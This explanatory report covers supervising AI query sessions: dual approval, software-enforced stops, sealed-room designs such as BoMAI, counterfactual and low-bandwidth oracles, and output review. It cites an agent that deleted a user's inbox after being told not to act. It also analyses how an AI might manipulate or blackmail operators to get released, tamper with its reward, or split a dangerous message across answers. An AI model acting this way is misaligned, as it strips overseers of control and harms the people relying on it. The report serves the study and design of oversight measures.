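For the most sensitive requests, one approver may not be enough. NIST's catalogue includes control AC-3(2), dual authorisation, also called two-person control. The organisation lists the commands or other actions that need it, and the system carries out each one only after two authorised people have approved it.

In a query session, the system would hold the text until two approvers had signed in separately and approved the same version, and would then send it to the model. The requester should not count as one of the approvers. Neither a thief with one approver's password nor a single approver with a grudge could get a question through.

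NIST presents the control as protection against insiders, but its main weakness is that two insiders can cooperate. NIST suggests that organisations consider rotating the duty so that a dishonest approver cannot rely on having the same partner. It also tells them to consider the risk of requiring two approvals when public or environmental safety calls for an immediate response. During a storm, a grid operator may have no time to find a second approver. Because the operator can set relays without AI, its emergency procedure should be to do the work by hand rather than let one person query the model alone.

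Dual authorisation proves that two permitted people approved a request, but not that both of them read it. The review of answers is the place to consider whether a second reader finds errors that the first one missed.

### Why the system must enforce the stop

In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, connected an AI agent called OpenClaw to her email. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and told it "don't action until I tell you to", according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which software condenses a long conversation to fit the amount of text the model can handle. Yue said the agent lost her instruction in the process. In a post that Fortune (2026) quoted, she described watching it "speedrun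 deleting your inbox". The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* adds that she repeatedly told it to stop.

Yue gave this explanation herself, and she was not sure she had found every cause. Whatever the causes, the weakness was that her instruction was one more piece of text for the model to take into account, and nothing outside the model prevented it from deleting a message without her consent.

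The alternative is to put the stop in software the model does not control. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its programming tool, the tool itself enforces the permission rules. A written instruction can influence what the model tries to do, but not what the tool allows. If a rule blocks deleting files, an attempt to delete one fails even when the model has lost every instruction about it. Teaching slides from UT Austin separate two decisions an organisation has to make: what an agent can reach at all, and when it must pause to ask.

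At the question gate, the software mainly has to stop the requester, since the model has not yet received anything. Telling the model to answer only approved questions would be weak protection, because a requester could falsely claim to have approval. It is better if only the approval system holds the credentials for reaching the model, and it releases a question only when the text matches a valid record. The organisation must also close other routes, because an engineer with a personal account for the same model could bypass the gate.

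Digital signatures can strengthen the record. IETF's *EP Authorization Receipts* (2026) proposes a scheme in which a named approver signs the exact action with a key that nobody else holds, and the system accepts the signature only once. An outside auditor can then verify the approval without trusting the operator's logs. *CHEQ* (Rosenberg, White and Jennings, 2025) proposes another signed format, which also lets a person supply details that a tool needs without showing them to the AI agent. A utility could use this to keep a substation's name from the model and add it back afterwards. Both proposals are drafts by individuals, not agreed standards, and *CHEQ* expired in April 2026.

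### The grid operator's question

Suppose the protection engineer in the substation example first submits this request:

> The factory extension is going to overload our protection. What is the best way to set up protection in this area, and what else should we change? Full network model and equipment list attached.

The approver sends the request back with several objections. The relay is going to disconnect a healthy line, but the request says it will be overloaded, which could lead the model to recommend larger equipment. "The best way" gives no criterion for judging an answer, and "what else should we change" is broad enough to bring back advice on anything from staffing to new power lines. The request also leaves out the figures a reviewer would need to check the result. A question about one relay doesn't need the network model or the equipment list.

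The engineer rewrites the request:

> A relay disconnects a line when the current stays above 600 amperes. Peak load on the line will rise to 640 amperes. The weakest fault current is 1,400 amperes. The backup relay waits 0.6 seconds, and this relay's delay must be at least 0.3 seconds shorter. Propose one threshold in amperes and one delay in seconds, and show how each meets these conditions. Propose no other changes. If no setting meets the conditions, say so.

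The approver compares the figures with the current load forecast and fault study, removes the substation's name from both files and approves the request.

| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Text | The exact wording of the second request |
| Attached data | Current load forecast and fault study, without the substation's name, each with a fingerprint |
| Purpose | Planning study for one relay; no permission to install the result |
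| Model | Named version and access level, with no tools |
| People | Names of the requester and the approver, with the time of approval |
| Validity | One submission, before the end of the next working day |
| Void if | The text, files, model or requester changes, or the utility revises the forecast, the fault study or the backup relay's delay |
| Follow-up questions | None without a new approval |

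The second request follows the 2012 rules closely. It poses a narrow problem, the answer is easy to check, and engineers can reload the old setting. It also leaves the model little to work out, because the text gives the range for the threshold and one subtraction gives the longest possible delay. An experienced engineer could choose both values without help, and a utility would have little reason to go through this process for one relay.

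The same kind of question is more valuable for a network of two hundred relays, where changing one delay can upset the gap with several neighbours. Finding a full set of values that works is hard, but checking the gap between any relay and its backup still takes one subtraction. However, the approver would have to give the model access to more of the network, which would expose more sensitive data.

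The model got the delay wrong even when asked about a single relay. But the approved text stated the required gap, so the engineer reviewing the answer could check it against that figure.

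## What does a locked terminal or sealed room achieve?

Once the approver approves the relay question, the engineer submits it at the locked terminal, which enforces the conditions in the approval record, such as a single submission and no follow-up questions. Theoretical designs go further, either sealing the person and the machine in a room together or limiting what an oracle AI can gain from its answers. These designs address the danger that an AI will choose its answers for their effect on the outside world, which a locked terminal does little to prevent.

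### Ordinary measures at the terminal

The terminal mostly controls where information can travel, which NIST treats separately from who may have access to it.

| Measure | What it prevents | What it leaves possible |
|---|---|---|
| No outside network except the route to the model | Sending the question or answer elsewhere | Leaks at the provider's end |
| No copying out | Taking the answer away before review | Memorising the answer or photographing the screen |
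| Time limit | Long conversations with no set aim | Harm within the limit |
| Session termination | Another person continuing under the same approval | Jobs still running on other computers |
| Full logging | Nothing directly, but it lets a reviewer reconstruct the session | Harm that happens before anyone reads the log |
| No memory between sessions | Material from one session turning up in the next | People bringing old material back in |

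If the provider hosts the model, the terminal has to connect to the provider's computers. The terminal then restricts the engineer more than the model, and the provider has to secure its end of the connection. OpenAI's approved-address rule for GPT-6 Cyber provides part of that security, since a thief with an engineer's key would also have to get onto the utility's network. But an address identifies the whole network, so the utility must still stop its other machines from reaching the model.

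NIST lists hardware called a data diode for information that should move in only one direction. A query session needs traffic both ways, so a single diode can't carry all of it, but one would suit the log. The terminal could send each log entry through the diode to a separate store, where nobody at the terminal could alter it.

NIST also describes filters that check data against maximum lengths, listed values or permitted ranges. In the relay case, a terminal that accepted only a threshold between 640 and 1,400 amperes and a delay of at most 0.3 seconds would have stopped the model's proposal of 0.4 seconds before the reviewer saw it, as well as any stray advice about the backup relay. A filter catches only what somebody could specify in advance. NIST suggests human review where software can't make the decision alone.

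### Locking, ending and resetting a session

Locking a terminal keeps a passer-by out of an absent engineer's session, but the session stays open. NIST's control AC-11, reproduced in CSF Tools' *AC-11*, calls for a device lock after a set period of inactivity, a rule that users lock the device before they leave it, or both. The lock stays on until the user signs in again. Tarleton State University's *AC-11* sets the period at no more than 15 minutes and requires the lock to hide what was on the screen. Open Security Architecture, which publishes NIST's controls with notes, warns that a lock is no substitute for logging out.

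STIGViewer's *Session Termination* describes a separate control, AC-12, which requires the system to end a session automatically under conditions the organisation sets, such as a period of inactivity, certain kinds of incident or a time of day. An inactivity limit never takes effect while the requester keeps typing, so a query session also needs a fixed end, such as thirty minutes after it starts or when the model has answered the one approved question.

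Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-12 Mappings* explains that AC-12 lets an organisation end a user's session without closing the network connection. AC-12 also makes an exception for processes that the user deliberately set up to continue after the session ends. This exception lets a long calculation finish overnight on an office computer, but in a query session it could leave an AI task running with nobody present. The terminal should therefore forbid background jobs, and the provider should cancel any request still running when the session ends.

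Resetting the model means starting every session from the same saved state, with none of the earlier conversation. One substation's data then can't appear in an answer about another, and the model can't learn across fifty sessions which explanations a reviewer tends to accept. The reset only works if it also clears uploaded files and stored notes.

People can undo a reset without meaning to. If the engineer pastes last week's answer into this week's question, the model gets that part of its history back, though the approver can at least see the pasted text. If the provider trains a later version on the session logs, the material returns in a form that no approver can see. Resetting also means that the engineer must supply the background again each time. People still have the history in the log, and they need it for the re-access review.

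### Boxed Myopic AI

A reset erases a model's memory but doesn't change its goal. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) addresses the goals of reinforcement learners, systems that learn to choose actions that earn a numerical reward. A sufficiently capable one might earn more by seizing control of the reward than by doing its task, and it would have a reason to remove anyone who could interfere. The paper's design, Boxed Myopic AI (BoMAI), is meant to make power over the outside world useless for earning reward.

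One period of use is an episode, and it runs as follows:

1. The operator enters a sealed room that contains the computer and starts the episode. The only door locks.
2. The AI prints a text of limited length on a screen.
3. The operator types a reply of limited length and gives a reward between 0 and 1.
4. Printing and replying continue for a fixed number of steps, *m*, within a time limit.
5. If the operator presses the button to leave early, the computer first ends the episode and records a reward of 0 for every remaining step. Only then does the door open.

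At step *j* of episode *i*, BoMAI chooses its output to maximise

> V = E[ r(i, j) + r(i, j+1) + … + r(i, m−1) ]

Here r(i, j) is the reward at step *j*, and the steps run from 0 to m−1. E is the expected value, given everything BoMAI has observed so far. BoMAI calculates it with the world-model to which it assigns the highest probability. A world-model is a program that predicts the observation and reward that will follow each possible output. The sum stops at the end of the current episode, which makes the AI myopic.

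Suppose an episode has ten steps, and after the fourth the AI could persuade the operator to leave and connect the computer to the internet. By doing so, the AI would lose up to six points from the remaining steps, and nothing the operator did outside could improve the four rewards already given. If the AI persuaded the operator at the very end instead, it would neither lose nor gain any reward.

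BoMAI keeps its whole history between episodes and learns from it, so the argument for safety rests on what the AI values rather than on resetting its memory. In some episodes a human mentor, separate from the operator, chooses the outputs. These episodes are more likely when BoMAI expects to learn more from the mentor, and their probability falls towards zero over time. Cohen and colleagues prove that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would.

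### A gap in the argument, and the repair

The episode's rewards are fixed by the time the door opens, but they are stored as numbers in a computer's memory, which somebody could change. An advanced AI might believe that its reward is the number the operator enters, or that it is the number the computer stores. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both beliefs fit the evidence equally well. An AI with the second belief would have a reason to trick the operator into arranging, after leaving, for someone to alter the memory.

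Cohen and colleagues address this by making BoMAI favour world-models that need little memory while the door is shut. Before any evidence comes in, BoMAI gives each world-model a weight proportional to β^ℓ, where ℓ is the number of memory cells the world-model may use during an episode and β is between 0 and 1. Memory between episodes is unlimited and carries no penalty, so a world-model can save cells by treating the outside world as frozen during the episode and computing the changes there afterwards. An AI that plans with such a world-model would predict no benefit from influencing events outside.

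Ten extra memory cells reduce a world-model's starting weight by a factor of about a thousand if β is 0.5, and by a factor of ten billion if β is 0.1. A revised version, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021), also penalises the number of internal states a program has, because doubling the states gives the program as much room as one more memory cell.

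### The eventual-benignity theorem

The main safety result concerns benign world-models. A world-model is benign if the reward it predicts does not depend on outside events that the AI's outputs in that episode could have caused. If Mᵢ is the world-model BoMAI considers most probable at the start of episode *i*, the theorem is

> lim (β → 0) P[ ∃ i₀ ∀ i > i₀ : Mᵢ is benign ] = 1

A smaller β makes the memory penalty harsher. If the designer chooses a small enough β, the probability that BoMAI plans with a benign world-model in every episode after some episode i₀ is as close to 1 as desired.

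The proof depends on three assumptions:

- **The truth is among the candidates.** BoMAI's set of world-models must include one that describes its real environment exactly.
- **Harmful world-models need more memory.** Any world-model that is accurate enough but not benign must use more memory during an episode than the true one.
- **Nobody has tampered with the computer.**

No real computer could run the algorithm, because the truth must be among the candidates. BoMAI would therefore have to simulate the entire world, along with a vast number of alternatives. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this and offer the design as theory that may guide practical systems later.

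The assumption about memory is the most open to doubt, and the evidence for it is thin. Cohen and colleagues looked at ten small simulated tasks on a public leaderboard, using the width of a successful neural network as a rough measure of memory. Larger environments tended to have wider networks. But two versions of a walking task, both described by 24 numbers, had networks 400 and 1,600 units wide, so difficulty evidently matters as well as size. A better test would compare an environment with a larger one that contains it, but they found no existing data of that kind. They present their comparison only as a sign that researchers could test the assumption.

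The theorem also guarantees that episode i₀ exists but doesn't establish when it occurs. The operator can't tell whether it has passed, and before it BoMAI might plan with a world-model that isn't benign. Cohen and colleagues expect the AI to learn early that an open door ends its reward, well before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans, though they call their own argument "hand-waving".

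### The operator and the room

The operator in this design rates work that software can't score, such as a research proposal. For simple tasks, a program could give the reward instead. An operator's rating also selects for answers that convince the operator, which may not be correct. Cohen and colleagues write that "having a human in the loop is not a safety measure". The safety argument depends on the closed door and on all rewards being given before it opens.

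The AI could still try to blackmail the operator by threatening damage outside. Cohen and colleagues reply that it could act outside only through the operator, who can defeat the threat by doing nothing after leaving. That works if the operator recognises the threat. But the utility wants to act on the AI's answer, and an AI whose goals don't extend to the outside world has no reason to prevent harm there. Such an AI might propose a bad relay setting simply because the operator was likely to rate it well.

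In the proposed room, the operator sits in a glass box surrounded by two layers of near-vacuum and two of concrete, inside a metal cage that blocks radio waves. The operator types by interrupting laser beams and can't reach the computer. If air leaks into either vacuum, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the installation with the operator inside. Cohen and colleagues estimate that the operator's risk is well below a coal miner's, and they believe a large company could afford the room. They only sketch how to stop vibrations from carrying a message through the glass box's support.

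These precautions exist because the AI can affect the outside world only through the operator. A utility could apply the same idea cheaply by having the engineer leave phones outside and rate the answer before opening the door. A phone call during the session would break the isolation even if the computer had no network connection.

The timing of the reward is easier to get wrong. The re-access review compares predictions with results, and people can safely use that comparison to decide on future access. If the provider also used it to reward the model in training, the reward would depend on events outside the room, which would restore the incentive the room was built to remove.

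### The counterfactual oracle

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017), another version of the paper behind the pick-from-a-list oracle described earlier, assumes that the confinement is perfect. It also assumes that at least one possible answer would lead its readers to release the oracle, and that the oracle is clever enough to find it. If release brings the highest reward, the oracle will give that answer. The paper's counterfactual oracle design removes that reward.

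People ask this oracle to predict something measurable. A random draw then decides what happens to the answer. Usually the oracle gets a reward of 0 and shuts down, and only afterwards do people read the answer. Occasionally the system erases the answer before anyone sees it. In that case an automatic process waits for the real outcome and scores the prediction. The reward is

> R = I × S(F, o)

where *o* is the oracle's answer, *F* is the true value and *S* is the score. *I* equals 1 if the system erased the answer and 0 if people read it. A common choice for *S* is −(F − o)², which is highest when the answer equals the expected value of *F*. Because only erased answers count, the oracle does best by predicting what will happen if nobody reads its answer.

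Suppose a grid operator asks for next January's peak load on a line, and the system erases 1% of answers. If nobody reads the forecast, the load will reach 640 amperes. If people read a forecast of 640, they will move some load to another line and the peak will be only 590. The expected rewards for two possible answers are:

- For 640: 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × −(640 − 640)² = 0
- For 590: 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × −(640 − 590)² = −25

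The oracle answers 640. In the usual case people read the answer and act on it, and the peak is 590. The forecast turns out wrong, but it gave the operator the warning they needed. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) argues more generally that someone who asks about future risks wants predictions that help prevent the predicted outcome. An oracle whose reward depended on being right after people had read its answer would avoid such warnings and give forecasts that come true once people have read them.

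People may still act even if nobody reads the answer. If the utility's own engineers would have spotted the overload and moved the load anyway, the oracle would answer 590, and the operator would never learn of the danger.

In a small experiment, Armstrong and O'Rourke also trained a simple neural network to predict the profits of 26 invented companies, where publishing a prediction changed the result. A company that would have made 6 made 7.8 if the oracle publicly predicted 6. The network's error fell to zero on erased predictions but not on published ones. It learned only from erased predictions, which would be a serious drawback in practice because, if 1% of predictions were erased, collecting 500 scored answers would take about 50,000 questions.

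People also can't simply ask again when the system erases an answer. The oracle could predict that they would read a second oracle's answer, and its prediction would then describe a world in which someone did get a forecast. In a discussion under *Oracle paper*, a post announcing the work, a reader suggested having the oracle assume that all its future answers will be erased too. Armstrong preferred to make erasures rarer. At 1%, two erasures in a row would happen once in 10,000 pairs, and people who had lost several answers in a row might behave so oddly that predictions about them would be of little use. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant in which answers are erased only in the imagined world the oracle uses for planning, so the user never loses a real answer.

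### Questions the counterfactual oracle can't serve

This design is unsuitable for urgent questions, because the user may get no answer and can't ask again. The AI also can't forecast how well its own advice will work, because it predicts what would happen if nobody received it.

The question also needs an outcome that a machine can score. Asking whether a medical treatment works is useful only if someone tests the treatment whenever the system erases the answer. Armstrong (2019), in *Contest*, offered $1,000 for good questions to put to oracles. One of the paper's examples asks which research team to fund. The people asking commit in advance to fund two randomly chosen teams for a year if they don't see the answer, and to compare the results, so that there is an outcome to score.

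The relay question asks for a proposed setting, so it would need to be reworded to ask for a prediction. *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest* reports that the best entries for this design asked what people would have produced if they had done the work themselves. The utility could ask which setting its own engineers would choose after a month's study. If it asked a separate question for each of 200 relays, with a 1% erasure rate, the engineers would have to do about two of the studies. The oracle would save a lot of labour, but it would have no incentive to propose a better setting than theirs.

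### The low-bandwidth oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke's low-bandwidth oracle picks its answer from a list. People read the answer, and the oracle's reward may depend on what happens next. The protection comes from the list, which excludes anything that could persuade a reader to release the oracle.

The length of the list sets a ceiling on how much information an answer can carry. With *n* options, the ceiling is log₂(n) bits. One answer with three options carries at most 1.585 bits, so twenty such answers carry at most

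> 20 × log₂(3) ≈ 31.7 bits

That is enough to distinguish about 3.5 billion combinations, but it is less than four characters of ordinary text at eight bits per character. An oracle could hardly fit a persuasive argument into that.

The terminal's range filter works in a similar way. If it accepts only whole amperes from 641 to 1,399, and delays from 0.01 to 0.30 seconds in steps of 0.01, there are 22,770 possible answers, or about 14.5 bits. A page of 3,000 characters could carry up to 24,000 bits. The approved request also asked the model to show how its values meet the conditions. Most of the room for persuasion is in that explanation, which the reviewer doesn't need in order to check the values.

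Limiting an answer to a few bits restricts how much information it can carry but doesn't limit the harm it could do. A one-bit answer to "Should we cut this hospital's supply?" could kill people. Whoever writes the list of allowed answers has to consider what would happen if the operator acted on each one.

Several safe answers can also add up to an unsafe one. Armstrong and O'Rourke imagine that people trust any message of up to 5 bits but have a question with 1,024 possible answers, which takes 10 bits. They could ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second. If they can judge only the combined answer, each oracle might supply half of a dangerous message. Resetting the system between the two requests may not prevent this, since a capable oracle might work out what the other would say. Armstrong and O'Rourke would check and score each part before asking for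 the next. The 31.7 bits is therefore the total that twenty answers could carry together, and it shouldn't reassure anyone who can't check them one at a time.

### Questions the low-bandwidth oracle can't serve

People write the list of possible answers, so it doesn't help with an open question, such as how to design a new kind of relay. Long lists help only up to a point. A list of 1,024 candidate settings still limits the answer to 10 bits, but people have to vet every entry.

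The oracle also does badly when its answer changes which option is correct. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of a stock that rises because the oracle named it. A right answer can also make itself wrong, as when an operator asks which of three transformers will run hottest this week and then cools the one the oracle names. The oracle would then do better to name a different transformer. A counterfactual oracle would handle the transformer question well. The low-bandwidth oracle suits questions whose best answer stays the same whether or not anyone hears it.

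Some answers are hard to score even after people act on them. If people fund only the research project the oracle recommends, they can't tell whether another would have done better. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest also funding a random project from the oracle's list of options, and rewarding the oracle by how far its choice outperforms the random one. A utility could similarly use simulation to compare the oracle's chosen relay setting with one drawn at random from the candidates.

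### Whether the AI would care about only one answer

BoMAI and both oracles need an AI that pursues only its reward for the current episode. A reader of *Oracle paper* objected that this amounts to assuming the AI "will play nice". An oracle that planned ahead could give a manipulative answer every time and wait for someone to read it. Armstrong replied that people set the oracle's goal, so in theory they can limit that goal to a single episode and train the oracle accordingly.

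The researcher Paul Christiano questioned that step in the comments on Armstrong's contest. He wanted an argument that training will actually find a model with the desired property, rather than the argument that a trained model won't manipulate because manipulation earns no reward. Another commenter, evhub, pointed out that a system that cares only about its own reward could look almost identical in tests to one that cares equally about rewards to its copies.

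This objection is strong for present-day models, because developers shape a model's aims indirectly through training and can't write them as a formula. If the objection is right, the counterfactual oracle would lose its main protection, since nothing else limits what its answers contain. BoMAI would lose its reason to ignore the outside world, although the room would still block messages during an episode. The low-bandwidth oracle would keep the most protection, because even an AI with long-term aims can't give an answer that isn't on the list.

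### Setting up the isolation correctly

A terminal with a forgotten network route is not isolated, even if the approval record lists it as isolated. Experienced developers make this kind of error. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had misconfigured some of its own cybersecurity evaluations, which left them less isolated than it intended.

NIST has organisations decide in advance what the system does with data when a filter fails, such as block or quarantine it. Blocking is the safer default for a query session. NIST's catalogue also lets administrators switch filters on and off, which helps with legitimate exceptions but can easily leave a gap. The requester should not be able to switch filters, and the log should record every change.

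Someone who didn't build the terminal should test it from the inside, for example by trying to reach an outside website, save an answer to a memory stick, and keep typing past the time limit. To test the reset, the tester can give the model an invented code word in one session and ask for it in the next. A correct reply proves that something carried over, but a wrong reply is weaker evidence that nothing did, because the system may have stored the word even if the model doesn't repeat it. Checking the stored files is more reliable where the provider allows it. The tester should repeat these checks after every software update, since an update can reopen a closed route.

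## How are answers reviewed before they are released?

When the session ends, the relay answer is still in the locked terminal's store and nobody may use it yet. In the output review, a reviewer keeps the answer on hold while checking it in a way that doesn't rely on the model's own explanation. The reviewer records a decision, then releases the answer, returns it to the requester or destroys it.

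### Checking the relay answer

The requester may read a proposed relay setting while it is on hold, but if an answer might contain a method for attacking a control system, the reviewer should read it first.

The reviewer should work out what an acceptable answer looks like before reading the model's. The approved question already limits the relay's threshold to between 640 and 1,400 amperes and, given the backup relay's wait of 0.6 seconds, its delay to at most 0.3 seconds. The reviewer can then see immediately that the model's proposed delay of 0.4 seconds is too long.

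A reviewer who starts with the model's explanation might miss the error. Suppose that, in the explanation, the backup relay waits 0.7 seconds, so a delay of 0.4 seconds leaves the required gap of 0.3. The subtraction is correct, so checking the reasoning line by line would not reveal the mistake. The 0.7 is wrong, and the reviewer will discover this only by looking up the backup relay in the utility's own records.

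A filter on the terminal could have rejected the delay without a reviewer, but it would have accepted a threshold of 650 amperes. That is only 10 amperes above the forecast peak, so the load might exceed the threshold on an unusually hot afternoon. The reviewer looks for such problems by simulating faults and heavy loads in the software the utility already uses. A computer can do the whole check for a few kinds of answer, such as formal proofs, but for most others a person has to choose the tests.

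In the original example, the reviewing engineer shortened the delay to 0.3 seconds. Because the reviewer chose the new value, another engineer should check it, just as another approver should read a rewritten question. *Setting up output checking processes* (Green, Kendal and colleagues, 2024) gives similar advice to services that let researchers analyse confidential data. It says checkers may approve part of a submission, but researchers shouldn't expect them to edit results.

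### Release, return or destroy

The record should identify the exact answer, the reviewer, the data and software used in the check, and the reason for the decision. If the reviewer releases the relay setting, the field engineer can be sent only the two numbers, since the engineer doesn't need the explanation.

If the reviewer returns the answer, the requester learns the reason and can submit a corrected question, which needs a new approval. Somebody should count the returns, because each new attempt is another chance for a bad answer to get through. For example, if the reviewer has a 20% chance of missing each bad answer and the model gives five in a row, the probability that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%.

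Destruction is meant for answers that would be dangerous in almost anyone's hands, but it is hard to do completely because the terminal's log contains a copy, the provider may have another, and the reviewer has already read the text. The organisation could delete the copies it controls and keep only a digital fingerprint and the reason for the decision, but then nobody could later investigate why the model produced the answer. In most cases, a reasonable compromise is to keep a sealed copy that two named people must open together.

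### How OpenSAFELY releases results

Research data services have reviewed outputs in this way for years, with human analysts in place of an AI model. OpenSAFELY, developed at the University of Oxford's Bennett Institute, lets approved researchers study patient records from England's National Health Service without direct access to them. The records stay in the data centres of two companies, TPP and Optum. As of January 2026, OpenSAFELY had temporarily closed research access to Optum's data because of a funding question. Researchers write their code on dummy data, and the platform then runs it on the real records.

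The results stay inside the secure environment until they have passed through these steps:

1. The researcher looks at the results in a program called Airlock and removes anything that could identify a patient.
2. The researcher fills in a form that explains each file and the protections applied to it. After submission, the researcher can't edit the request.
3. Two trained checkers examine each file independently. They can approve it, ask for changes or reject it.
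4. If either checker has concerns, the request goes back to the researcher, who can explain, revise or withdraw the file.
5. Once every file has two approvals, a checker releases the files to a website where the researcher's collaborators can view them. Publication also requires approval from NHS England, according to the Bennett Institute's *Introducing Airlock* (2025).

Software enforces the most important of these rules. According to OpenSAFELY's *About Airlock*, the program requires the set number of reviews, keeps them independent and stops researchers who are also checkers from reviewing their own requests. The checkers can't see the raw records either. They take a course and must pass an exam that includes sample requests to review.

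OpenSAFELY's output checking service received 447 requests between July 2021 and October 2022, and the checkers answered 49% of them within two days and 91% within seven, according to the Bennett Institute's *Running the OpenSAFELY Output Checking Service* (2023). Those figures measure the time to a reply, and requests that need changes take longer to reach release. Reviewers logged the time they spent on 75 requests in late 2022. About 55% of the reviews took less than ten minutes and about 95% less than half an hour. OpenSAFELY now aims to reply within five working days.

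Ten minutes is often enough because the checkers look for a short list of known problems in familiar kinds of tables and graphs. A utility could expect similar speed when reviewing relay settings in a fixed format, but not when reviewing a thirty-year plan for the network.

UK Biobank, a health study of 500,000 volunteers, let approved researchers download its data to their own systems until late 2024. In April 2026, data from the study appeared for sale on the Chinese website Alibaba. Three research institutions in China had downloaded it legitimately, according to AP's *Health data of 500,000 members of a UK project offered for sale* (2026). The listings were removed before anyone bought the data, and the institutions lost their access. Vetting researchers gave UK Biobank little control over data they had already downloaded.

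UK Biobank now plans an automated check on data leaving its platform. The Whistler's *UK Biobank Breach Exposes 500,000 Records On Alibaba* reported that the full system would probably not be working until late 2026, and that a limit on file size would apply until then. Such a limit makes it harder to remove a whole database, but it would not stop a dangerous AI answer, which might be only a few lines long.

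### What the checkers catch and what they miss

Most of the problems that OpenSAFELY's checkers find are ordinary mistakes. According to its *Review process for release requests*, about 30% of rejections are for unrounded counts, about 25% are for missing explanations, and about 20% are for small counts that the researcher should have removed. Researchers often round the counts in a table but calculate the percentages from the exact counts. For example, if a table shows 15 out of 40 patients next to 32.5%, a reader can work out that the true count was 13.

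These shares cover only what the checkers caught, not how many unsafe files got through, so they can't be used to calculate a catch rate.

OpenSAFELY's *Updated disclosure control guidance* also describes a flaw in OpenSAFELY's own earlier rules. Researchers originally had to remove every count of 5 or less and, if they rounded the rest, to round to the nearest 5. The smallest remaining count was 6, and since 6 and 7 round to 5 but 8 rounds to 10, any 5 in a published rounded table had to stand for 6 or 7. Two careful checkers could both have approved such a table because it followed the rules. Researchers now remove counts of 7 or less before rounding. The smallest published figure is therefore 10, which could stand for anything from 8 to 12, and every larger figure also has five possible values.

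Other risks are invisible in the file under review. *Understanding output checking* (Green, Ritchie and Smith, 2020), a report for the EU's statistics office, describes one called dominance, which it considers almost impossible to detect from the output alone. For example, a table might give the total turnover of forty firms in a town, which looks anonymous. But if one multinational accounts for nearly all of it, the total is a close estimate of that company's turnover.

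Two tables that are safe separately can also reveal personal information when combined. In the report's example, one output from a survey gives €25,000 as the highest salary among people aged 18 to 23. Another gives €35,000 for people aged 18 to 24. Anyone who sees both knows that a 24-year-old in the survey earned €35,000. A complete check is impossible because it would have to compare each new output with every combination of past and future ones. Services therefore decide how far back to look.

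AI query sessions have the same problem. Fifty harmless answers about single substations could together show an attacker where the network is weakest, and a reviewer who sees only the current answer can't notice this.

### These checks protect privacy, not accuracy

A data service's disclosure check doesn't test whether a result is true. If a researcher accidentally swapped the treated and untreated patients, the results might show a useful drug as harmful. The table could still have properly rounded counts and no small groups, in which case the checkers would be right to release it.

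Green, Kendal and colleagues recommend keeping quality checks out of the review, because they take different skills and more staff. They also report anecdotal evidence that researchers take less care when they believe the service will check their work. They are also sceptical of checking whether results fall within a project's approved purpose, because in a study of low pay almost any figure on wages, housing or commuting could be relevant.

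*Output Review Process v2.0* (Testa, Postlethwaite and colleagues, 2021) describes how ICODA, an international alliance for sharing health data, separated a mandatory privacy review from an optional review for scientific soundness. In the scientific review, reviewers look for unexplained anomalies and run spot checks. In exceptional cases, they rebuild the researcher's workspace, rerun the analysis and compare the results. ICODA allowed two weeks for the privacy review and two more for the scientific review.

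Reviewers of supervised AI sessions need to check answers for both sensitive content and correctness. The check for sensitive content corresponds to the privacy check and makes sure that an answer contains no attack method or confidential network data. The check for correctness includes running the relay simulation and looking up the backup relay's delay. An organisation that copied only the OpenSAFELY procedure could release answers that contain nothing sensitive but are wrong.

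Reviewers also have less reason to trust an AI model than a human researcher, because the model may be misaligned. Green, Kendal and colleagues assume that researchers don't falsify outputs or hide information in them, and consider this well supported by evidence. That assumption is reasonable for trained people who could lose their access and their reputation.

### Does a second reviewer help?

OpenSAFELY and ICODA both use at least two reviewers, and Green, Kendal and colleagues call two checkers the current best practice. Second checkers have been studied most in hospitals, where a nurse often has to ask a colleague to check a dose before giving it to a patient.

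The evidence that double-checking works is weak. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, 2020), a systematic review in *BMJ Quality & Safety*, found thirteen studies that tested it. According to Patient Safety Solutions, ten were observational, two were randomised trials, and one was a randomised trial in a simulated setting. Only three of the thirteen were of good quality, and one of those found significantly fewer errors with double-checking. No study found a difference in harm to patients. The review concluded that there was too little evidence to show that two checkers do better than one.

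That conclusion is as much about the quality of the research as about the practice. Most of the comparative studies didn't define an independent check or find out whether nurses had carried one out. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, a patient safety organisation, agreed that good studies were scarce. But it argued in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers From Using Them* that hospitals should keep using independent checks selectively.

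For a later study in the same journal, *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook, Li and colleagues, 2020), observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients on children's wards. The researchers distinguished independent checks from "primed" ones, in which the first nurse gives the second information that could influence the result, for instance by holding up the syringe and saying "that's 5 millilitres, isn't it?"

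Hospital policy required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses usually complied, but only 36 of those checks (about 1%) were independent, while 3,296 were primed. Primed double-checking did not reduce the number or severity of errors compared with a single check. Each double-check took an average of 6.4 minutes, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses.

Errors were less common and less serious when nurses double-checked a dose although the policy didn't require it, perhaps because people check better when they choose to. But the nurses also chose which doses to check, and more careful nurses may have checked more often, so an observational study can't establish the reason. The study also included only 36 independent checks, too few to tell whether they work.

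For AI answers, the hospital evidence matters mostly for how the second check is done. A second engineer who first hears "the model suggests 0.4 seconds and I think it's fine" is doing a primed check, and that evidence gives little reason to expect much from it.

### Why independence matters

A short calculation shows how much depends on independence. Suppose each of two reviewers misses a share *m* of bad answers, and an answer is released only if both approve it. If *c* is the correlation between their misses, the share of bad answers that both miss is

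> P(both miss) = m² + c × m × (1 − m)

A correlation of 0 means that one reviewer's miss makes the other's no more likely. At 1, they always miss the same answers. If each misses 20%, the results are:

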